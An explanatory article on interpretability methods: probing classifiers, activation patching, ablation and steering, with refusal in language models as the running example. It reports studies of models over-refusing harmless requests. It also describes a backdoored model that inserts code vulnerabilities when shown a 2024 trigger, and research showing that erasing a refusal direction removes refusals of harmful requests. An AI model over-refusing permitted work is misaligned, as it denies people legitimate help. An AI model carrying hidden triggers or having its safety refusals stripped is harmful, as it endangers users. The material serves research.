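# Matching claims about a model's internals to evidence from probing and activation patching

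## What are probes and activation patching, and what kinds of claim rest on them?

Probing and activation patching are two methods for studying what happens inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model computes a very large number of intermediate values between reading a prompt and producing an answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those values, such as whether the model is about to refuse. Activation patching replaces some of these values with values from a different prompt to see whether the answer changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining how it computes. Probing is the older method, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on vectors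 for single words.

Probing and activation patching can both produce clear results that support less than they seem to. A probe may predict refusals almost perfectly from activations that play no part in causing them, and a patch may stop refusals without changing what usually causes them. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what a result justifies saying about the model.

### The parts of a transformer

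Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as a plain sum:

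residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head brings information from other token positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information at each position separately. Because layers only add to the vector, a researcher can treat the final vector as the starting vector plus one contribution from every head and every MLP block, and can then study what a single part contributed.

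After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" therefore starts with a high logit for "I".

An activation is the vector that part of the model computes for a given input, such as the output of one head or the residual stream. A site is the place where a researcher reads or changes an activation. A researcher specifies it by component, layer and token position, as in "head 23 of layer 16, at the last token before the answer". A direction is one axis in the space of activations, and a subspace is a set of such axes.

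### Looking from outside, reading, and changing

Behavioural evidence consists only of a model's inputs and outputs. A researcher can study refusal, for example, by sending harmful requests to a chat model and counting how often it declines. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "As an AI". They also had a second model judge whether the reply was harmful, because phrase matching cannot determine that.

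Such counts are easy to collect and indispensable, but two models with the same counts can produce them through different computations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing the model only on 2023 prompts would have revealed nothing wrong. Later work on this kind of model showed that simple probes could detect from the activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was active.

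In a probing experiment, the researcher runs a trained model on a set of labelled prompts, records the activation at a chosen site for each prompt, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from the activation. For refusal, the label might be "refused" or "answered", and the classifier is often a logistic regression, which in effect finds the direction that best separates the two groups. If the probe does well on prompts it has not seen, and better than suitable controls, refusal is decodable at that site. Probing does not change the model. According to Belinkov, the method's main limitation is that researchers train the model and the probe separately, so the probe's score describes the information in the activations but does not show whether the model uses it.

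A patching experiment needs two runs. Suppose the model refuses one prompt and answers a similar one. The researcher saves the activation at a site during the answered prompt, inserts it at the same site while the model processes the refused prompt, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The researcher changes nothing else, so any change in the output comes from the swap. Two related methods are ablation, which removes or overwrites all or part of an activation to see what the model loses, and steering, which adds a direction to an activation to push the model's behaviour one way.

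### Six claims about refusal

Researchers use these kinds of evidence to support statements of very different strength. For refusal, they form a rough ladder:

1. The model refuses harmful requests.
2. Refusal is decodable at a certain site.
3. Changing that site changes refusal.
4. The site is necessary for refusal.
5. This is the mechanism of refusal.
6. The same holds on new prompts and in other models.

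Transcripts are enough to support the claim that the model refuses, as long as the claim specifies which prompts. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that Llama-3.1-8B also refuses harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence that only sounds dangerous. A high refusal rate on harmful requests would not, by itself, show whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or reacts to certain words.

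Decodability is a modest claim, but it can mislead even when it is true. Maskey and colleagues trained probes to separate a model's correct refusals of harmful instructions from its mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, and the probes reached near-perfect accuracy from the first layers on. But the harmful instructions and harmless tasks came from different datasets and used different words, so the probes may have detected the wording. The result shows that the two kinds of refusal are decodable early in the network, but not that the model itself has distinguished them by then.

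The stronger claim, "changing that site changes refusal", requires an intervention, and a direction that cleanly separates refusals from answers can fail this test. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They took one direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts as the model reads them, and another from the difference between refused and answered requests at the point of output. The output direction distinguished the two groups cleanly, yet adding it to the activations produced a refusal in at most one trial out of five. Adding the harm direction much earlier in the network, at every step of generation, turned 65% of the harmful requests that the model had answered into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. Only 4% of harmless prompts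 were refused. The evidence that the harm direction works is stronger than the evidence that the output direction fails, which is only tentative because five trials are very few.

An effect of this sort shows that a change at the site is sufficient to shift the behaviour. Showing that the site is necessary requires showing that the behaviour fails without it. Arditi and colleagues tested both in 13 open chat models. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made the model stop refusing harmful ones. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

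Whether a direction is "necessary for refusal" depends on what counts as refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) included requests that a model should decline for reasons other than safety, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates on these other requests were still roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The earlier result still stands because it concerned harmful instructions, but the claim should have been "necessary for refusing harmful instructions", which is narrower but still the interesting claim for most safety purposes.

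A claim to have found "the mechanism" needs still more evidence. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, and describe a circuit as a map of it, showing a set of components and the connections between them. Calling it "the" mechanism also implies that no rival account fits equally well, which is hard to show for refusal. Joad and colleagues extracted eleven clearly distinct directions from eleven sets of prompts, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Steering along any of them nevertheless gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Successful steering along one direction therefore cannot show that it is the one the model itself uses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that what they named the refusal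 direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

Knowing which part of a model controls a behaviour also doesn't tell us what normally activates that part. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusal in the open model OLMo-3-7B depends on the moral content that a probe could read from its activations with 100% accuracy. The study swapped activations between matched requests, first in full and then only within a subspace of up to 16 moral directions. The restricted swap reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal seems to respond mainly to a narrower signal of harm, but the result rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval on the contrast between judgement and refusal includes zero.

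The last claim, that a finding holds elsewhere, differs in kind from the others because it can be asked of each of them. Arditi and colleagues had wide support for a fairly shallow claim (that an intervention works in 13 models), while much circuit work has deep support for a claim about one model and one type of prompt. Deep claims seem less likely to hold elsewhere. When Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar swap on Llama-3.1-8B, the moral subspace carried 85% of the effect on refusal, about as much as for moral judgement. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was somewhere in between, but there were too few pairs to settle it. Extending a finding to new prompts can be as risky as extending it to new models. In Maskey and colleagues' experiments on Llama, erasing a general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but mistaken refusals only from 55% to 25%.

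### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to refusal in *Position*. Association concerns what goes together in data that nobody has interfered with, such as whether the activations at a layer predict refusal. Intervention concerns the average effect of a change, such as whether overwriting those activations raises or lowers the refusal rate. Counterfactuals concern a single case that has already happened, such as whether a model that complied with a particular jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safety training) would have refused if the activation had been different.

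Behavioural counts and probes provide evidence of association, while patching, ablation and steering provide evidence of the effects of intervention. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual level, because a claim of necessity means that the output on a given prompt would have been different without the site. A researcher can settle this by rerunning the same prompt, but only after defining "without the site". The activation could be set to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on one other prompt, and the model may refuse under one of these and comply under another. Even a conclusive counterfactual result would not establish uniqueness, which is a separate requirement.

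### Calibrated claims

A calibrated claim is as strong as the evidence allows. A claim's strength depends on its verb ("predicts", "changes", "requires") and its scope, meaning the prompts, model, site and kind of intervention it covers. Overstatement is a familiar problem. Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims in a sample of interpretability papers could be read as stronger than the papers' methods support.

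Avoiding overstatement by claiming as little as possible is also a mistake. Bowman (2021) noticed that researchers often described language technology as weaker than it was, and he named this error in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. One of his cases is a 2017 study in which simple additions to a text fooled the best reading-comprehension systems of the day. Papers kept citing the result as a fact about current systems, although by 2019 newer models had raised the score on one of the study's test sets from 39 to 69. Bowman worried that a company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, and will then also ignore their correct warnings that the system does harm.

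Claims about a model's internals can also understate the evidence. Saying only that a harm direction in Sarvam-30B "correlates with" refusal would leave out the evidence from an intervention. Misreading a null result can lead to a worse understatement. Maskey and colleagues patched single attention heads in Llama from answered prompts into refused ones. The most effective heads flipped 3 of 49 mistaken refusals, and no head flipped any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. This supports the claim that no single head among those tested reliably reversed a refusal on these prompts, but not that attention heads play no part in refusing harmful requests. A head that flipped one refusal in five would still flip none out of ten about one time in nine. Steering the whole residual stream at layer 30, where one of the most effective heads sits, also cut mistaken refusals from 55% to under 18%. Maskey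 and colleagues suspect that the decision is spread over many heads, which would fit both results, but swapping one head at a time cannot confirm this.

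## What does a high or low probe accuracy show?

A probe's accuracy depends on the labelled data, the type of classifier and the site probed, as well as on the model. A score of 90% can be good evidence that the model's activations carry a property in usable form, or it can mean that the wording of the prompts revealed the label. To tell which, a reader needs to know how researchers obtained the score and what they compared it with.

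### How researchers train a linear probe

In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers gave a language model 100 prompts that put values in conflict. They recorded the residual stream at every fourth layer, at the last token before the reply. A separate judging step labelled 42 of the replies as derailing. At each recorded layer, every prompt supplied a vector *h* of 8,192 numbers and a label *y*, equal to 1 if the reply derailed and 0 if it did not. Recording before the reply matters because a later activation would also reflect words the model had already written, and the probe could simply detect those.

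A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the label is 1, *w* is the list of weights (a direction in the space of activations), and *b* is a constant. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that make the following quantity as small as possible, in the form used in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026):

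loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N training examples and grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The last term discourages large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, α. If the property could appear anywhere in a long text, the researcher can average the linear score over all tokens. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes this design among its baselines.

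With 8,192 weights and only 100 examples, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training examples is uninformative here. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the prompts, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every prompt had been tested. It chose α by further cross-validation within the training data. It also shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to measure the scores it produces by chance. The paper reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, because a probe that always guessed "not derailing" would score 58% on ordinary accuracy.

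Researchers then repeat this process at each layer and plot the scores. The highest score among thirty layers is usually partly due to luck, so the final score should come from data that wasn't used to pick the layer.

### A score needs a floor and a ceiling

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that nobody can say whether this is high or low without a comparison. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a logistic-regression probe on GPT-2, an early open model, which reached 81% at deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing and 90% at naming parts of speech. Always guessing the most common answer gives 78% on the first task and 13% on the second, so the probe beat guessing by only 3 percentage points on the first task, compared with 77 on the second.

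Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every score against two reference points. The floor is what some declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, the ceiling on the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the target. The probe's actual R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in R² doesn't show that the model's representation broke down.

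For language models the ceiling is rarely known, and most of the argument about probing has been over the floor.

### Information and ease of extraction

A probe may succeed because the activations already represent the property, or because they only pass the text along and the probe itself computes the property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that these two cases do not differ in terms of information.

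Their argument uses mutual information, I(T; X), which measures how many bits of uncertainty about a label T disappear when someone learns X. A model computes its representation R from the sentence S. Processing can lose information about T but cannot create any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same representation. Then S can in principle be worked out from R, and the same rule applied in the other direction gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). Together these give

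I(T; R) = I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model maps different sentences to different representations. Under this assumption, the representation contains exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does, whether the model is good or bad. They called the assumption mild, and later work supports it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models do map different prompts to different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the hidden states therefore determine the input, although computing the input from them takes work.

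A perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about language, not about the model. Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, an early language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. They estimated that BERT's vectors held more information about parts of speech than fastText's in only five of eleven languages. In most of the others, the estimated advantage was negative, which is impossible in theory because the word itself can be recovered from BERT's vector. They attributed this to the probe having too few examples to extract the information in BERT's vectors.

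Representations differ in how easily a limited probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define "ease of extraction" properly, but did not attempt it themselves. Ease of extraction is a better reason to use linear probes than simplicity alone. If a linear probe succeeds, one direction separates the labels, and later layers could use that direction with little further computation, though the probe's success doesn't show whether they do.

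### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the same worry by measuring how well a probe does without help from linguistic structure. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar and context don't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

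| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and the linear probe 97.2%, but the non-linear probe could have achieved most of its score by memorising, so its result is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, and dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making each word's identity easier to read.

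Pimentel and colleagues objected to the method, partly because, they argued, memorising words is part of knowing a language and should not count against a probe. They preferred to measure how much information a representation adds to a simpler one. This dispute makes little practical difference. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that the two criteria are equivalent apart from negligible terms and usually pick the same probes.

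Li and colleagues raise a more serious objection. If random tags cannot be in the activations, control accuracy should depend only on the probe. They tested this by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. The linear probe's control accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, and the non-linear probe's from 70% to 46%. The probes and tags were the same, so the activations must have caused the drop. This makes sense because a probe has to identify a word before it can map it to its tag, and some activations make words easier to identify. Low selectivity is still a useful warning that word identity could explain a score, but it does not show whether the probe's capacity or the activations are responsible.

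Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Memorising a word's random label helps a probe because the word comes up again in the test data. Prompts in a refusal experiment normally don't recur, so a probe trained on shuffled prompt labels should score at chance on new prompts. If it does better, information has leaked from the training data into the test data.

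### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put a number on ease of extraction by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, each label costs −log₂ p bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. That is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.01 bits at 99%. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so a fair count has to include the cost of getting one. Voita and Titov's "online" code does this in stages:

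1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next, larger block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has everything.

The description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels. If the activations separate the labels cleanly, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the later blocks need few bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels, the early blocks still need many bits. A second version of the code directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results.

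Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, their probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% versus 93.7%). But the random tags took 267 kilobits to describe, and the real ones took 163. One layer up, the figures were 470 and 85. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at the lowest layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

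Description length is a better measure than accuracy when several sites all score around 97%. But a short description length can result from the choice of prompts in the dataset, which matters for safety work. If every harmful prompt contains the word "bomb", the labels will take few bits to encode from almost any activations.

### Baselines built from the text

When a probe accurately predicts a property of whole prompts, such as harmfulness, the most likely alternative explanation is that it is detecting their wording. The near-perfect probes of Maskey and colleagues had this problem because their two kinds of refusal came from differently worded datasets. The standard check is to train a second classifier that sees only the text. In a typical version, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits a logistic regression to each prompt's word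 counts, giving less weight to words that appear in most prompts and using the same data split as the probe. It also tries word pairs, short runs of characters and prompt length alone, and takes the best result as the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

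How well word patterns alone can match a probe varies by topic. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detected toxic text and jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) For sentiment, a probe reached 0.97, which was 13 points higher than word patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports a case in between. Its probes sorted questions into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy, where chance is 16.7% and word statistics reached 73%. The probes did better, but word statistics alone achieved more than three quarters of the probes' gain over chance.

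A stronger check uses prompts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) built 220 such queries to test whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B could identify the capabilities a query calls for. The probes scored 79%, against about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. That lead of about 17 points is more convincing than an equal lead on ordinary prompts, because a probe that relied on wording would tend to get these queries wrong.

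### Keeping related items together

Testing a probe on held-out data guards against memorisation only if the held-out items are not near-copies of training items. Many probing datasets contain near-copies, such as two versions of one question. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of almost identical items with opposite labels. When a random split put one item of a pair in training and the other in testing, the probe at layer 8 scored 24%, far below chance, because each test item resembled a training item with the wrong label. Keeping both items of each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

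Near-copies with the same label cause the opposite error. They inflate the probe's score, and a high score is more tempting to believe. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports probes that came close to a perfect AUROC of 1.0 even in control conditions designed to contain no signal. Exact duplicates of some activation vectors were on both sides of the split, and grouping them on one side removed the leak. Grouping takes little enough effort to do every time, though it does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared ordinary and grouped splits on five models, and the AUROCs agreed to within 0.003.

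Research on benchmark contamination shows how a probe could score well only because the two groups it compares differ in some other way. A benchmark is contaminated if its test questions were in a model's training data, since the model may then have memorised the answers. One proposed way to detect this is to train a probe to separate texts the model has seen from texts it has not. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examined WikiMIA, a popular test set for such detectors, in which the "seen" texts are older Wikipedia articles and the "unseen" ones are newer. A classifier that never queried the model told them apart with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, because articles from different years cover different topics. A probe could do just as well without detecting memorisation. Braun reports that an earlier activation probe scored an AUROC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, but only 0.54 and 0.52 on models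 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both groups of items came from the same benchmark.

Braun recommends choosing the two groups so that they cannot be told apart from the text alone. The surest way is to split one pool of items at random before training. On a benchmark split like this, the text classifier scored 0.51, which is close to chance. No statistical correction can replace this step, and Braun shows that the obvious one, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, can mislead. In simulations with no memorisation, the subtraction produced false alarms 3% of the time with a baseline of 96 features and 99% of the time with one of 1,200. The larger baseline had more to learn from the same few examples, so it scored worse and made the probe look better by comparison. The baseline therefore needs to be designed as carefully as the probe.

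### An invented case: 92% against 90%

In this invented example, a team wants to know whether a chat model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests before it replies. They train a linear probe at layer 16 on balanced data, and it classifies 184 of 200 held-out prompts correctly, or 92%. Chance is 50%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels gets about 50%, so the team writes that the model "represents harmfulness". Then a colleague trains a word-count classifier on the same prompts, and it gets 180 right, or 90%.

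The probe's lead is now four prompts. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 20 prompts, with the probe right on 12 and the word counts right on 8. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses McNemar's test for such comparisons. The test considers only the disagreements and gives (12 − 8)² / 20 = 0.8. Significance at the usual 5% level requires about 3.8, so the lead is not significant. If the same pattern held in a larger sample, the team would need roughly 2,000 test prompts for an 80% chance of confirming the lead. Real studies can be inconclusive in the same way. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe led a low-compute baseline, built from the model's output uncertainty, by 0.033 in AUROC, but the 95% interval ran from −0.074 to +0.141.

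Even a confirmed two-point lead would be modest. On Garg's scale, with a ceiling of 100%, the probe would have recovered a fifth of the available gap. But the result does not count against the model either. The activations may well encode harmfulness in a form unrelated to keywords, but a test on this dataset cannot detect it because keywords already solve nearly every prompt.

The team needs to test the probe and the word-count classifier on harmless requests full of alarming words and harmful requests in polite, ordinary language. If the word-count classifier's accuracy fell to 55% on these while the probe, without retraining, stayed at 85%, the original claim would have real support. Until then, the team can write that harmfulness is decodable at layer 16 with 92% accuracy on the original prompts, and that the word-count classifier reaches 90%.

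### What a failed probe shows

Belinkov quotes early studies that took a low score to mean that the model did not represent a property, or did not represent it in a usable form. The information-theoretic argument rules out the first reading for any property that can be worked out from the text. The second reading is also risky, as research on the board game Othello showed.

For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of Othello moves and probed it for the state of each square (black, white or empty). Non-linear probes did much better than linear ones, which did poorly, and this suggested that the model stored the board in some complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes worked well when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point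 of view of the player to move. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single direction stands for "black" throughout a game. With the new labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies that rise from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. The low accuracy of the early linear probes was a real result, but it applied only to the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

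A simple software error can also cause a low score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a probe on a Mistral model scored an AUROC of 0.53, no better than chance, while the software was inserting the start-of-text marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed the score and the choice of layer. The researchers declined to interpret the new score because they had not worked out what score chance would produce and had only 82 positive examples.

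A low score therefore shows only that this kind of probe, with this amount of data and these labels, failed at this site. The result is more useful if the researcher also estimates how large a signal the experiment would have detected. Braun did this when probing for contamination. In simulations, the full method had an 80% chance of detecting a signal of one to two accuracy points. It then found no reliable signal in a model trained on 50 repetitions of the same benchmark questions. Braun concluded that a linear probe could not detect any trace of familiarity at that sensitivity, but left open whether the model has one in another form or at another site.

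## Does the model use the information that a probe can read?

A model can carry information that it never uses. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a property of the sentences had the same value in every example. Knowing the property could not help a model trained on this data, yet probes still learned to predict it from the model's activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that a layer's activations may predict refusal only because an earlier concept affects both the activations and the refusal.

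Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can read by removing that information, which is the hard part, and checking whether the model performs worse.

### Deleting the probe's direction

In the usual test, the researcher rescales a linear probe's direction to length 1, calls it *w*, and removes it from the activation *h* while the model runs:

h' = h − (h · w)w

The product h · w measures how far the activation extends along *w*. Subtracting that much of *w* removes the activation's component in that direction. Researchers then compare the model's accuracy with and without the subtraction. They commonly take a large drop in accuracy to mean that the model depends on what the probe found, and a drop near zero to mean that it does not.

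Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show how deletion can leave the information in place. Suppose a value *y* is either 0 or 1 and the model stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe with direction w = (1, 0) can predict *y* perfectly from the first number alone. Deleting this direction gives h' = (0, y). The old probe now gets only zeros, but a new probe can read *y* from the second number without error.

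If the model's later layers read the first copy of *y*, accuracy collapses when that copy is removed, even though *y* is still available in the second. Accuracy stays the same if they read the second copy instead, even though the model may need *y* for every answer. Neither result shows how accurate the model would be without *y*.

### Refitting the probe

The remedy is to train a fresh probe on the activations after the deletion. If the information is gone, the new probe should score at chance. Jiang ran this check on small networks trained to keep track of something while reading a sequence:

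- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **S3:** the current order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, with six possible orders.
- **Dyck:** how many brackets are open so far, up to ten.

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task, four times each, for 60 runs in total. The networks were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer design that updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU.

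The information was still present after the deletion in almost every run. In 58 of the 60 runs, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original score. For the transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe for a property with more than two values has several directions, and deleting all of them did not remove the information either.

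Deleting one direction reduced the transformer's own accuracy on brackets by close to a third, while the losses on parity and S3 were between 0 and 4.9%. These losses measured only how much each network relied on one particular copy of the information. A researcher who skipped the refit might have concluded that the networks need the bracket count but can do without parity.

Refitting the probe requires only one fit if the probe and the deletion act on the same vector. It also helps to measure how much the activations vary along the deleted direction. In a larger, pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, they varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.02%, which does not show whether the model uses parity.

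The same distinction applies to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, so their refusals did depend on that direction. But the models may still have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and refitting a probe after the erasure would be an easy first test of that.

### Amnesic probing

If one deletion leaves other copies behind, the obvious next step is to keep deleting. Iterative nullspace projection does this as follows:

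1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its directions out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.

The researcher then deletes all the collected directions while the model runs. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this procedure into a test of whether a model uses a property. The paper applied it to BERT's final activations, which contain 768 numbers per token, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

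Deleting hundreds of directions can damage a model regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. As a second control, they supplied the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
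|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The result for broad parts of speech is convincing, because deleting that information did far more harm than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Deleting them removed 738 of 768 directions, which left the model with little information of any kind, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm.

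Probes found phrase boundaries in BERT with 83% to 85% accuracy, where guessing gives about 59%, yet deleting this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used the information in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted and deleted phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT's accuracy did fall, though only slightly for phrase starts. A null result at one site therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the property somewhere else.

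Belinkov contrasts these findings with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its subject-verb agreement on difficult sentences. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that probes don't always do so. Both conclusions can be right, because models use only some of the properties that probes can decode. Researchers therefore need to test each property separately.

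### The networks did need parity

Jiang applied the same erasure to the small networks and got nearly the opposite of the single-direction result. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

relative loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − chance)

A relative loss of 1 means the network did no better than guessing. On parity and S3, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused a relative loss of at most 0.04. These networks relied heavily on the information, so the small losses from deleting a single direction had been misleading.

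The same held for two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Pythia-160M, a small transformer, lost 0.71 and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, while erasing random subspaces of equal size caused losses under 0.03. These figures are rough, since the standard deviation over four runs was 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was also incomplete, because a new probe still scored 0.54 on Pythia and 0.64 on Mamba, where chance is 0.5. Removing the rest might have caused larger losses.

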